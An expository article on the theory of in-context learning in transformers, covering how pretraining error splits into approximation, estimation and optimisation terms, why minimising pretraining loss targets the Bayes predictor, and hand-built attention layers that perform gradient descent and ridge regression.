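# Pretrained transformers as in-context learning algorithms: how pretraining error enters their guarantees

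## What does it mean for a transformer to act as a learning algorithm?

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to solve a new task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Many proofs of how well such a network learns follow the same plan. They show that pretraining, the first phase of training on many tasks, makes the transformer imitate a procedure that statisticians already understand, and then they extend that procedure's guarantees to the transformer. The imitation is never perfect, so much of the theory tracks where the error comes from, how large it is and how it affects the final guarantee.

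### Learning from a prompt

Interest in the subject goes back to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put demonstrations of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, added one unfinished case and let the model complete it without updating the weights. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the score rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with several. They described pretraining as a slow learning loop that adjusts the weights, and gave the name "in-context learning" to a faster loop that runs within a single pass over the prompt. They left open whether the model learns a task from scratch in context or only recognises one from its training data.

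*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates in-context learning with a six-line prompt. The first five lines each pair the moves of a chess opening with a landmark, such as the London System with Big Ben and the French Defence with the Eiffel Tower. The other three use the Spanish, King's Indian and Scotch openings. The sixth line has the moves of the Italian Game and no landmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered "Colosseum", although the rule that links opening to place to landmark appears nowhere in the prompt.

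Theorists work with numerical tasks because nobody can write down the distribution of all such puzzles. Suppose a hidden rule multiplies two input coordinates by two unknown weights and adds the results. The prompt contains the examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −1, followed by the query (2, 1). The weights must be 3 and −1, so the answer is 5. If the second example were (0, 1) → 4, the answer to the same query would be 10. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on prompts of this kind, with 20 coordinates, and its error came close to that of least squares. The theorems describe this set-up more closely than they describe GPT-3.

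### What the transformer computes

Here, a transformer is a function that maps a sequence of vectors to a prediction. Ching and colleagues lay out the prompt as a table with one row for each example and one for the query. Each example's row holds its input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$. The query's row holds its input, a zero in place of the answer, and a marker that identifies it as the query. Every row also has some blank columns that serve as scratch space.

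The table then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two steps. The attention step compares every row with every other row and adds to each a weighted sum of the rest. In the usual version, row $h_t$ becomes

$$h_t + \sum_j a_{tj}\, V h_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\!\big( (Q h_t)\cdot(K h_j)/\sqrt{d_k}\big),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, $d_k$ is the length of the vectors under comparison, and the $a_{tj}$ sum to one over $j$. The feed-forward step applies the same small network to each row separately. After the last block, one entry of the query's row is the prediction. Attention is the only place where information crosses from one example to another. The matrices also keep their size whatever the number of rows, so the same weights can process ten examples or a thousand.

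### The pretraining game

The formal setup requires a distribution $\pi$ over tasks. In the toy regression example, a task is a pair of hidden weights; in general, it is a joint distribution $P$ of inputs and answers. We generate each pretraining sequence as follows.

1. Draw a task $P$ from $\pi$.
2. Draw $n$ examples $D_n = (X_1, Y_1), \dots, (X_n, Y_n)$ from $P$, and independently one more pair $(X, Y)$, the query and its answer.
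3. Give the model $D_n$ and $X$, hold back $Y$, and record the squared error $\{Y - f(D_n, X)\}^2$.

With $M$ independent sequences, the training loss of a model $f$ is the average

$$\hat R_M(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\{Y^{(m)} - f(D_n^{(m)}, X^{(m)})\big\}^2 .$$

Training searches a class $\mathcal F$ of transformers, with a given depth, width and bound on the weights, for one with low training loss. The one with the lowest training loss is the empirical risk minimiser. The goal, though, is a low population risk $R(f)$, the expected squared error on a new sequence from a new task.

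| Symbol | Meaning | Also written |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | distribution of pretraining tasks | $D_{\mathcal F}$, $P_{\mathcal H}$, $\rho_f$ |
| $M$ | number of pretraining sequences | $\Gamma$, $T$ |
| $n$ | context length, the number of examples before the query | $k$, $N$ |
| $T$ | number of rounds in a decision problem | |
| $\hat f$ | the trained model | $\hat f_\Gamma$, $\hat f_T$ |
| $R(f)$, $\hat R_M(f)$ | average loss on fresh tasks, and on the pretraining data | |

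The letter $T$ is the treacherous one, since several papers use it for the number of pretraining tasks.

Experiments use variants of this setup. Garg and colleagues scored the model after every prefix of the prompt instead of only at the end, and drew 64 fresh prompts at each of 500,000 training steps, so $M$ is 32 million. Ching and colleagues also used 32 million sequences in their simulation, but drew 16 from each regression function, so the sequences contain only 2 million distinct tasks and lack the independence that the theorems assume.

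### Why fixed weights amount to an algorithm

Once training ends, $\hat f$ is a fixed function of a dataset and a query. For a given dataset $D_n$, the function $x \mapsto \hat f(D_n, x)$ is a prediction rule. So $\hat f$ maps datasets to prediction rules, which is what statisticians call a learning algorithm.

Ridge regression has the same form. It stacks the example inputs in a matrix $\mathbf X$ and the answers in a vector $\mathbf y$, computes $\hat w = (\mathbf X^\top \mathbf X + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf X^\top \mathbf y$, and predicts $\hat w \cdot x$. The formula stays the same when new data arrive. In a transformer, the weights correspond to the formula. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says that the parameters store a general procedure, while the activations, the intermediate values of the forward pass, store information about the task from the current prompt.

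Mapping datasets to prediction rules is a weak requirement. A model that returns zero for every prompt meets it, and so does one that looks up the nearest task in a memorised list. The phrase "acts as a learning algorithm" becomes informative when we compare the model with a named procedure, the target algorithm, and state how closely their predictions agree and on which datasets. Most of the theorems establish only this agreement, not that the model performs the same computation, since a model could match ridge regression to six decimal places without inverting a matrix.

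Theorists have taken the target to be either the Bayes predictor or a specific algorithm. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model infers a latent concept shared by the examples in the prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account. In this account, $\pi$ is a prior, and the target is the Bayes predictor, the rule with the lowest average loss over tasks from $\pi$. Other theorists look for a specific algorithm that the transformer carries out. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, observed that attention has a dual form of gradient descent and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Others hand-built attention layers that carry out gradient descent or ridge regression.

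The Bayesian and algorithmic readings are largely compatible, since the first specifies what the output should be and the second specifies a way to compute it. In linear regression with Gaussian weights and noise, they give the same function, because ridge regression with the right penalty is the Bayes predictor. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, use the Bayesian view to say what pretraining aims at and the algorithmic view to show that a transformer can learn it. The Bayesian reading also makes the question that Brown and colleagues left open somewhat less pressing, because the same inference from the prompt looks like recognition when $\pi$ contains five tasks and like learning when it contains a continuum. None of this establishes that a given trained network is Bayesian. It seems safer to treat the Bayes predictor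 only as a reference against which to test a network, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) does.

### The argument in four links

Once a target algorithm is chosen, the argument consists of four claims. The theorem of Ching and colleagues illustrates each one.

1. **The target algorithm performs well.** This is ordinary statistics, with no neural network in it. The target here is local polynomial regression, which fits a low-degree polynomial to the examples near the query. If the unknown function has smoothness $\alpha$ and $d$ inputs, the method's squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks at the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, and no method has a faster worst-case rate.
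2. **Some transformer computes it nearly.** The proof specifies weights by hand and tracks the rounding errors. In this case the average loss of the constructed transformer differs from that of local polynomial regression by at most a constant over $n$.
3. **Pretraining on finite data finds a model close to it.** Training knows nothing of the hand-built weights. The claim is that the empirical risk minimiser, whatever its weights turn out to be, has an average loss on fresh tasks nearly as low.
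4. **Closeness carries the guarantee to new tasks.** If the new tasks also come from $\pi$ and squared error is all that matters, there is almost nothing left to prove. If they come from elsewhere, or if someone acts on the predictions, there is a good deal. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, for example, bound the error on a shifted set of tasks by a term that grows with the size of the shift and shrinks with the pretraining error.

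Zhao warns that the existence of good weights does not mean training will reach them. Ching and colleagues acknowledge that finding the empirical risk minimiser is typically intractable, and their theorem assumes that training gets within a stated tolerance of it.

Pretraining controls average loss, but two models can have the same average loss and make different predictions. When the target is the Bayes predictor and the loss is squared error, a small excess loss does mean that the model's predictions are close to the target's on average, because the excess loss equals the mean squared difference between them. Much of the theory relies on this identity. For any other target, a small excess loss does not guarantee that the predictions are close.

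### Where pretraining error comes from

Pretraining error is the amount by which the trained model's average loss on fresh tasks from $\pi$ exceeds that of the target algorithm $A$. Let $f_0$ be the transformer in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest population risk. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

$$R(\hat f) - R(A) = \underbrace{R(f_0) - R(A)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\big[R(\hat f) - \hat R_M(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R_M(f_0) - R(f_0)\big]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\hat R_M(\hat f) - \hat R_M(f_0)}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

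The approximation error arises because a transformer of limited size may be unable to compute $A$ exactly. It can be negative, since a transformer may have lower loss than ridge regression on the tasks in $\pi$, but not when $A$ is the Bayes predictor. The estimation error arises because training uses only $M$ sequences, and a model's loss on those sequences differs from its loss on fresh ones. The optimisation error comes from training that stops early or gets stuck. If training ends within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the lowest attainable training loss, this error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

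For one model chosen in advance, the law of large numbers brings $\hat R_M(f)$ close to $R(f)$. This isn't enough to control the estimation error, because training chooses $\hat f$ after seeing the data, and among infinitely many candidates some will fit the data well by chance. We can account for this using the covering number, which is the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the class lies within a distance $\delta$ of one of them.

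Suppose each model in a class multiplies the average answer in the prompt by a single weight between 0 and 1, and that average always lies between −1 and 1. Then every model's predictions are within 0.01 of those of a model with one of 50 weights (0.01, 0.03, and so on up to 0.99), so we need to account for luck among only 50 candidates instead of infinitely many. With $p$ such weights, the count is about $50^p$, but the bounds depend only on its logarithm, which grows in proportion to $p$. In the squared-loss theorems, the estimation error is roughly this logarithm divided by $M$.

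### What pretraining cannot remove

Even a perfect imitation of the Bayes predictor makes mistakes, because $n$ examples do not fully determine the task. Suppose each task is one unknown number $\theta$ drawn from $\pi$, the standard normal distribution, and each example is a reading of $\theta$ with noise of variance 1. The Bayes predictor adds up the readings and divides by $n+1$. Its average squared error about $\theta$ is $1/(n+1)$, so nine readings leave an error of 0.1. This error is the posterior variance, which does not depend on $M$.

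Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, keep the two kinds of error apart in a single bound. For a harder regression problem, they show that the average error is at most a constant times

$$r_n + n^{-a} + \frac{H+1}{M} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} .$$

Here $r_n$ is the error due to having only $n$ examples, $n^{-a}$ is the approximation error (where $a$ can be as large as one likes if the transformer is large enough), and $H$ plays the role of the logarithm of the covering number. More pretraining tasks help the model learn a good procedure, but it still sees only $n$ examples of each new function. How much it must learn from those examples depends on what the tasks have in common. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) studies tasks with a shared structure that the model can learn during pretraining, so that it then needs only a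 short context, mainly to identify the current task.

### An average over tasks, or a promise about one

All of these quantities are averages over $\pi$. Garg and colleagues say that a model learns a class of functions in context if it predicts well for "most" of them, but their formal definition requires only a small average error.

A predictor with a low average error can still have a large error on some tasks, as the example with nine readings shows. For a particular $\theta$, the Bayes predictor's expected squared error is $(\theta^2 + 9)/100$, which is 0.09 when $\theta$ is 0 and 0.34 when $\theta$ is 5. The plain average of the readings has an error of 1/9, about 0.11, for every $\theta$. Averaged over $\pi$, the Bayes predictor has the smaller error, 0.10 against 0.11, but the plain average is the better choice for someone whose task is $\theta = 5$, which is rare under $\pi$.

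Imitation error makes this worse, because a trained model can be far from its target on rare tasks while barely raising its average loss. Yan and colleagues quantify the difference between guarantees for most tasks and for one fixed task when the model estimates quantities such as treatment effects. A number of pretraining sequences roughly quadratic in the complexity of $\pi$ is enough for a guarantee that holds over most tasks. A guarantee for one fixed task requires exponentially many if it must cover every model that nearly minimises the pretraining loss.

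## Why does minimising pretraining loss point to a Bayesian learner?

The aim of pretraining is a low average loss on held-back answers, and the procedure doesn't explicitly use a prior or a posterior. But a short proof shows that, whatever the architecture, the model with the lowest average loss over tasks from $\pi$ is the Bayes predictor with $\pi$ as its prior.

### The best answer to each prompt

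Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With unlimited pretraining data, a fourth head follows in 4/5 of the sequences that begin with three heads, because most of those sequences come from coins that favour heads. The model receives the same prompt in all of them, so it must make the same prediction each time, and the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average outcome, 4/5. This is also the posterior mean of the coin's chance of heads, because each task's share of these sequences is proportional to how common the task is under $\pi$ multiplied by how often it produces the prompt, which is Bayes' rule.

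The general argument is the same. For a fixed prompt $(D_n, X)$ the model outputs one number $a$, and

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-a)^2 \mid D_n, X\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D_n, X) + \big(\mathbb E[Y \mid D_n, X] - a\big)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on $a$, and it is zero when $a = \mathbb E[Y \mid D_n, X]$. A model that can choose its answer separately for each prompt does best by choosing this one every time. If $g$ is the task's true regression function, so that $Y = g(X)$ plus noise with mean zero, the best rule is

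$$f_B(D_n, X) = \mathbb E[g(X) \mid D_n, X],$$

the posterior mean.

The Bayesian learner minimises the pretraining loss over all functions, and a trained model's loss exceeds that minimum by its approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. The argument determines the answers only on prompts that $\pi$ can produce, because answers to other prompts do not affect the pretraining loss. The training data determine the prior, so if they reuse a finite list of tasks, the posterior ranges over that list.

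If the examples are independent draws from the task, their order carries no information about it, so $f_B$ gives the same answer for any order. It is easy to test whether a transformer does the same, and one whose answers depend on the order still has some avoidable error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that averaging any model's answers over all orderings of the examples never raises its average loss. Order can matter when each example is chosen based on earlier ones, or when the task changes within the prompt.

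### Splitting the error in two

How much worse than $f_B$ is some other model $f$? Set the noise aside for a moment and measure errors about $g(X)$. We can write

$$g(X) - f = \big[g(X) - f_B\big] + \big[f_B - f\big].$$

Once the prompt is fixed, the second bracket is a fixed number, and the first averages to zero because $f_B$ is the mean of $g(X)$ given the prompt. When we square and average, the cross term vanishes:

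$$\mathbb E\big[(g(X)-f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(f - f_B)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(g(X) \mid D_n, X)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

Adding the noise variance to both sides gives the population risk $R(f)$. Wakayama and Suzuki call the left-hand side the in-context risk and average it over all context lengths up to a maximum. The identity is classical, as they note, and holds for any bounded predictor.

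Pretraining can reduce only the Bayes gap, which is the pretraining error when the target algorithm is $f_B$. The posterior variance does not depend on $f$, so only more examples can reduce it, and they do so only on average. For example, with the uniform coin, the posterior variance is 0.0069 after nine tails in a row, and a head on the tenth toss raises it to 0.0107.

Suppose the task is a single weight $w$ drawn from $N(0,1)$, and answers are $wx$ plus noise of variance 0.25. The prompt has four examples with mean answer $\bar y$, and the examples and query are all at $x=1$. The prior contributes a precision (inverse variance) of 1 and the examples contribute $4/0.25 = 16$, so the Bayes predictor is $\tfrac{16}{17}\bar y = 0.941\,\bar y$ and its risk is $1/17 = 0.0588$. A model that returns $\bar y$ has a risk of $0.25/4 = 0.0625$, so its Bayes gap is 0.0037. This matches the mean squared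 difference between the two predictions, which differ by $\bar y/17$. Since $\bar y^2$ averages 1.0625, that mean is $1.0625/289 = 0.0037$.

Perfect pretraining would therefore cut this model's error by about 6%. Four more examples would cut the Bayes predictor's error to $1/33 = 0.0303$, or nearly in half. The same calculation for other context lengths gives:

| Examples $n$ | Bayes predictor's risk | Risk of returning $\bar y$ | Bayes gap |
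|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.2500 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 0.0588 | 0.0625 | 0.0037 |
| 16 | 0.0154 | 0.0156 | 0.0002 |
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.00002 |

The gap shrinks much faster than the risk, because the prior matters less as examples accumulate. At 64 examples, both rules have a loss of about 0.254 on noisy answers, and the difference would be too small to see on a training curve. So a near-optimal loss on long prompts is weak evidence that a model uses its prior, and short prompts are a better test.

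Wakayama and Suzuki bound how fast the Bayes gap falls with $M$ for a simplified transformer. They also suggest that, because large language models are trained on so much data, the posterior variance is essentially the only risk left. The identity does not imply this, because the Bayes gap also includes approximation and optimisation error, which more data may not remove.

### Log loss and the posterior predictive

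Language models output probabilities, and their training minimises log loss, $-\log q(Y)$, where $q(Y)$ is the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. The target is now a whole distribution. Let $q_B$ be the posterior predictive distribution, which averages each task's distribution of answers, weighted by the task's posterior probability. Given the prompt, answers follow $q_B$, so the expected log loss of $q$ is

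$$\sum_y q_B(y)\log\frac{1}{q(y)} = H(q_B) + \mathrm{KL}(q_B \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(q_B)$ does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q_B\|q)$ is never negative and is zero only when $q = q_B$, so the posterior predictive is the unique minimiser. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, states this as a log-loss version of the result of Wakayama and Suzuki. In this version, the Bayes gap is the average divergence. The posterior variance corresponds only to the part of the entropy that would disappear if we knew the task. The rest remains because even someone who knows a coin's bias can't predict its tosses.

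The posterior mean and the posterior predictive can be quite different. Suppose the examples leave two equally likely tasks, one that always answers $-1$ and one that always answers $+1$. The posterior mean is 0, which neither task ever gives, while the posterior predictive gives $-1$ and $+1$ a probability of one half each. *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators* (Fu, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a robot that must copy a behaviour from a few demonstrations, where the average of several acceptable movements may not be acceptable itself. If the held-back answer is the best action for the task, a model that samples from the posterior predictive is doing Thompson sampling, a standard method for making decisions under uncertainty.

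### The price of a rare task

A Bayesian learner starts with little belief in a rare task, which sounds like a serious handicap when that task turns up. Under log loss the handicap has a simple ceiling. Suppose $\pi$ gives task $j$ the probability $\pi_j$, the true task $P_\star$ has probability $p$, and the inputs have the same distribution under every task. Let the Bayes predictor predict $n$ answers one after another, learning each answer before the next prediction. The probabilities it gives them multiply to the probability of the whole sequence under the mixture:

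$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} q_B(Y_t \mid D_{t-1}, X_t) = \sum_j \pi_j \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_j(Y_t \mid X_t) \;\ge\; p \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\star(Y_t \mid X_t).$$

The inequality simply drops every term of the sum except the true task's. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log q_B(Y_t \mid D_{t-1}, X_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log P_\star(Y_t \mid X_t) + \log\frac1p .$$

So the Bayes predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most $\log(1/p)$. For a task with prior probability $p = 10^{-6}$, this bound is 13.8 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), or an average of 0.138 per example over 100 examples. Since the expected excess on each example is never negative, it can reach 1 nat on at most 13 examples, however long the prompt.

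The bound holds for every sequence of answers, not just on average, and it doesn't require the tasks to be easy to tell apart. Two tasks that are hard to distinguish predict nearly the same answers, so confusing them adds little to the loss.

This bound requires the task to have positive probability, which no single task has when $\pi$ is continuous. In the example with the Gaussian weight, the total excess averaged over $w$ is $\tfrac12\log(1+4n)$, or 1.4 nats after 4 examples and 3.0 after 100. The total grows without limit, but the excess per example still goes to zero. The bound also applies only to the exact Bayes predictor. For a trained model, we must add its Bayes gap, which could well be largest on rare tasks because they contribute little to the training loss.

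### Which family does the task belong to?

Pretraining data usually mix different types of task. Wakayama and Suzuki model this with $K$ families, such as linear functions and polynomials. To generate each sequence, they draw a family, then a function from that family, then the examples. The Bayes predictor computes the posterior mean within each family and averages these means, weighted by each family's posterior probability.

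The $\log(1/p)$ argument also applies to families. If the true family has prior probability $p$, not knowing it adds at most $\log(1/p)$ to the total log loss, which is 1.1 nats for three equally likely families. This bound doesn't show how large the squared error is at a particular context length. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem does, but it requires stronger conditions.

The conditions concern how strongly each new example counts against a wrong family. Let $q_j$ be the posterior predictive of a learner who is certain that the family is $j$, and $q_\star$ that of a learner who is certain of the true family. Define

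$$Z_{j,t} = \log\frac{q_j(Y_t \mid D_{t-1}, X_t)}{q_\star(Y_t \mid D_{t-1}, X_t)} .$$

When the data come from the true family, two things must hold for every wrong family $j$ at every step.

- Given the examples so far, the average of $Z_{j,t}$ is at most $-\Delta_j$, for some fixed $\Delta_j > 0$. Each example must count against the wrong family on average.
- Large fluctuations must be rare. Given the examples so far, the average of $\exp\{\lambda(Z_{j,t}+\Delta_j)\}$ is at most $\exp(\lambda^2\nu_j^2/2)$ for $0 \le \lambda \le 1/b_j$. The published condition covers negative $\lambda$ too, but the proof does not need it.

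If in addition no function in any family exceeds $B$ in size, the posterior variance, averaged over prompts from the true family, is at most

$$r_n^\star + 5B^2\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\Delta n/2} + (K-1)\,e^{-Cn}\right).$$

Here $r_n^\star$ is the minimax risk of the true family, the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve on it with $n$ examples. $\Delta$ is the smallest $\Delta_j$, and $C$ is the smallest value of $\Delta_j^2/\{8(\nu_j^2 + b_j\Delta_j/2)\}$. Uncertainty about the family thus falls exponentially in $n$, and the context length needed to make it small grows only logarithmically in $K$.

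The proof sums the $Z_{j,t}$ to get the log-likelihood ratio of family $j$ to the true family on the whole prompt. This sum drifts down by at least $\Delta_j$ per example, and by a concentration inequality it is below $-\Delta_j n/2$ except with probability $e^{-C_j n}$, where $C_j$ is the value for family $j$ in the definition of $C$. Outside these exceptions, the total posterior probability of the wrong families is at most $\frac{1-p}{p}e^{-\Delta n/2}$. Each unit of probability on a wrong family adds at most $5B^2$ to the variance, with $B^2$ from the different spread within that family and $4B^2$ from its different mean. The remaining variance is that of a Bayes predictor given the true family, which is at most $r_n^\star$ because an average over the family is no larger than its worst case.

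The first condition is demanding because it must hold after any run of earlier examples, including a run of answers close to zero, after which a linear and a polynomial family would predict almost the same thing. In the case they work through, linear functions against series of higher-order terms, Wakayama and Suzuki establish the downward drift only from some example $t_0$ onwards, although the theorem requires it from the first. The start-up period $t_0$ is longer when the families have more coefficients and when the true function is small. So in this case the argument supports exponential decay only after the start-up period, not over the first few examples, where it would be most useful.

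The bound's constants are also loose. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and there are two equally likely families, each containing one function, and the two functions always differ by $\sqrt2$ noise standard deviations. Then $\Delta = 1$, $\nu^2 = 2$, $b$ is negligible and $C = 1/16$. The second term of the bound stays above $B^2$, the largest value the variance could take, until $n = 26$. But the average posterior probability of the wrong family, calculated directly, is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-n/4}$, which is already below 0.001 at $n = 26$.

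In simulations, identification is quick, though perhaps less complete than it first appears. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of three families and compared it with two exact Bayes predictors, one of which knew the family. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared errors were:

| Examples | Transformer | Bayes, family unknown | Bayes, family known |
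|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

By the risk identity, the difference between the transformer and the second column estimates the transformer's Bayes gap, which is 0.047 at five examples. The difference between the last two columns is the error added by not knowing the family, which falls from 14.0 to 0.60 to 0.096. At five examples the exact posterior puts only 0.1% of its weight on wrong families, on average, yet its error is still eight times that of the predictor that knows the family. One possible explanation is that a few prompts leave real doubt about the family, and on those prompts the families' predictions differ widely. Wakayama and Suzuki report that about three examples were often enough to identify the task, but that describes their simpler two-family experiment better than this one.

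### Lower bounds that hold for every $M$

The risk identity doesn't give the size of the posterior variance. Two papers from 2026 show that for rich classes of tasks, this variance can shrink slowly as the context grows.

Seo and Kim prove that the term $r_n$ in their bound, the error due to having only $n$ examples, is unavoidable up to a constant for every $M$. Their proof builds a hard task distribution from functions made of many small bumps, each pointing up or down at random. In a simple case, the functions have one input and change at a limited rate, the noise has variance 1, and there are $n = 1000$ examples. The input range is divided into ten cells, each with a bump of height about 0.1. Each cell holds about 100 examples, whose average has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the bump. The direction of each bump therefore remains uncertain, and the squared error is of order $0.1^2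 = 0.01$. The same calculation for other values of $n$ gives an error of order $n^{-2/3}$, the standard rate for such functions.

Pretraining doesn't help here, because each new task has freshly drawn bumps. A learner could see a million earlier tasks and learn that functions are made of bumps, how high the bumps are and where they sit, but it still wouldn't know which way the bumps point in a new task. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows $\pi$ exactly.

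Fu and colleagues obtain a similar result for models that generate outputs instead of predicting a number. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a class of smooth task distributions, they construct for each large $n$ a hard case in which every generator has an average error of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. This holds even with unlimited independent pretraining tasks, unlimited computation and full knowledge of $\pi$. Ignoring the constant, the bound falls from 0.21 at 100 prompt examples to 0.03 at 10,000. The posterior predictive achieves this rate throughout the class. It was exactly optimal under log loss and no longer is under total variation, but its error is at most twice the lowest possible.

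Both lower bounds hold for the worst task distribution, which Fu and colleagues allow to change with $n$. The error under a given $\pi$ may be much smaller. With the Gaussian weight, the posterior variance falls like $1/n$. Seo and Kim point to the extreme case in which every task is the zero function, so a model that always answers zero makes no error even with an empty prompt.

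## Can a transformer carry out the target algorithm accurately enough?

To bound the approximation error, theorists choose a transformer's weights by hand and check how closely its predictions match the target algorithm's. The simplest construction uses one attention layer to perform one step of gradient descent.

### One layer, one gradient step

Gradient descent fits a linear model $w \cdot x$ by starting at $w = 0$ and repeatedly moving $w$ in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, the first step with step size $\eta$ changes $w$ by

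$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave explicit weights for this step. They used linear attention, which weights each example by its raw comparison score instead of the exponential of that score. Write row $j$ of the prompt as a column vector $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, with a zero for the query's answer. The layer computes

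$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^n (W_V e_i)\,\big(W_K e_i \cdot W_Q e_j\big),$$

where the sum runs over the examples and leaves out the query. Starting from $w=0$, the weights are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n} I .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep only the inputs, so the score is $x_i \cdot x_j$. $W_V$ keeps only the answer and flips its sign. The answer in row $j$ therefore becomes

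$$y_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j) = y_j - \Delta w\cdot x_j .$$

The query's entry starts at zero and ends at $-\Delta w \cdot x$, so reversing its sign gives the prediction after one gradient step.

In the earlier prompt, the examples are (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −1, and the query is (2, 1). With $\eta = 2$, $\eta/n = 1$. The query's scores with the two examples are 2 and 1, so the layer adds $2\times(-3) + 1\times 1 = -5$ to the query's entry, and the prediction is 5, the correct answer. The answers in the example rows both become zero. In general, these entries hold the residuals, which are the answers minus the current predictions, and a second layer with the same matrices uses them to take the next gradient step.

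Standard softmax attention can't compute a gradient step directly, because its weights are always positive and sum to one. In experiments, von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax layer to match a gradient step. They argue that a second head can approximately correct the error by subtraction (a head is one set of attention matrices, and a layer adds the outputs of its heads). In theory, a modestly larger network can make up the difference. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, so two heads that use ReLU scores reproduce one linear head exactly. Ching and colleagues also show that two softmax layers followed by about $\log n$ feed-forward layers can approximate one linear layer.

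### How many layers ridge regression needs

One step was enough in the example because the two inputs were perpendicular and equally long. If the second input is instead (1, 1), with answer 2 from the same hidden weights, the matrix $\mathbf X^\top \mathbf X/n$ has eigenvalues 1.31 and 0.19. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error in $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 1/1.31$, the first step removes all the error along the first eigenvector but leaves 85% of the error along the second, which takes 30 steps to shrink a hundredfold.

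In general, let the eigenvalues lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and let $\kappa = \beta/\alpha$ be the condition number. After $L$ steps with $\eta = 1/\beta$, at most a fraction $(1 - 1/\kappa)^L \le e^{-L/\kappa}$ of the error remains. The error falls exponentially, so each further decimal place of accuracy requires the same number of additional layers.

A transformer could instead compute the ridge formula directly, but this requires inverting a matrix, which *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) describes as computationally demanding for a transformer. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) avoids a full inversion by using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an existing inverse when one more example arrives. Each update needs rows of length about $d^2$, where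 $d$ is the number of inputs, and a constant number of layers, so processing all $n$ examples requires a depth proportional to $n$.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, used gradient descent instead and obtained a depth that does not grow with $n$. With penalty $\lambda$, ridge regression minimises $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, and its condition number is $\kappa = (\beta+\lambda)/(\alpha+\lambda)$. If no input is longer than $B_x$ and the ridge solution is no longer than $B_w/2$, then

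$$L = \Big\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rceil + 1$$

layers with three heads each bring the prediction within $\varepsilon$ of ridge regression. The last layer applies the fitted weights to the query. With $\lambda = 0$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and $B_xB_w = 10$, an error of 0.01 takes 126 layers and an error of 0.001 takes 172. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers $\kappa$ from 10 to 5.5 and the first figure to 70.

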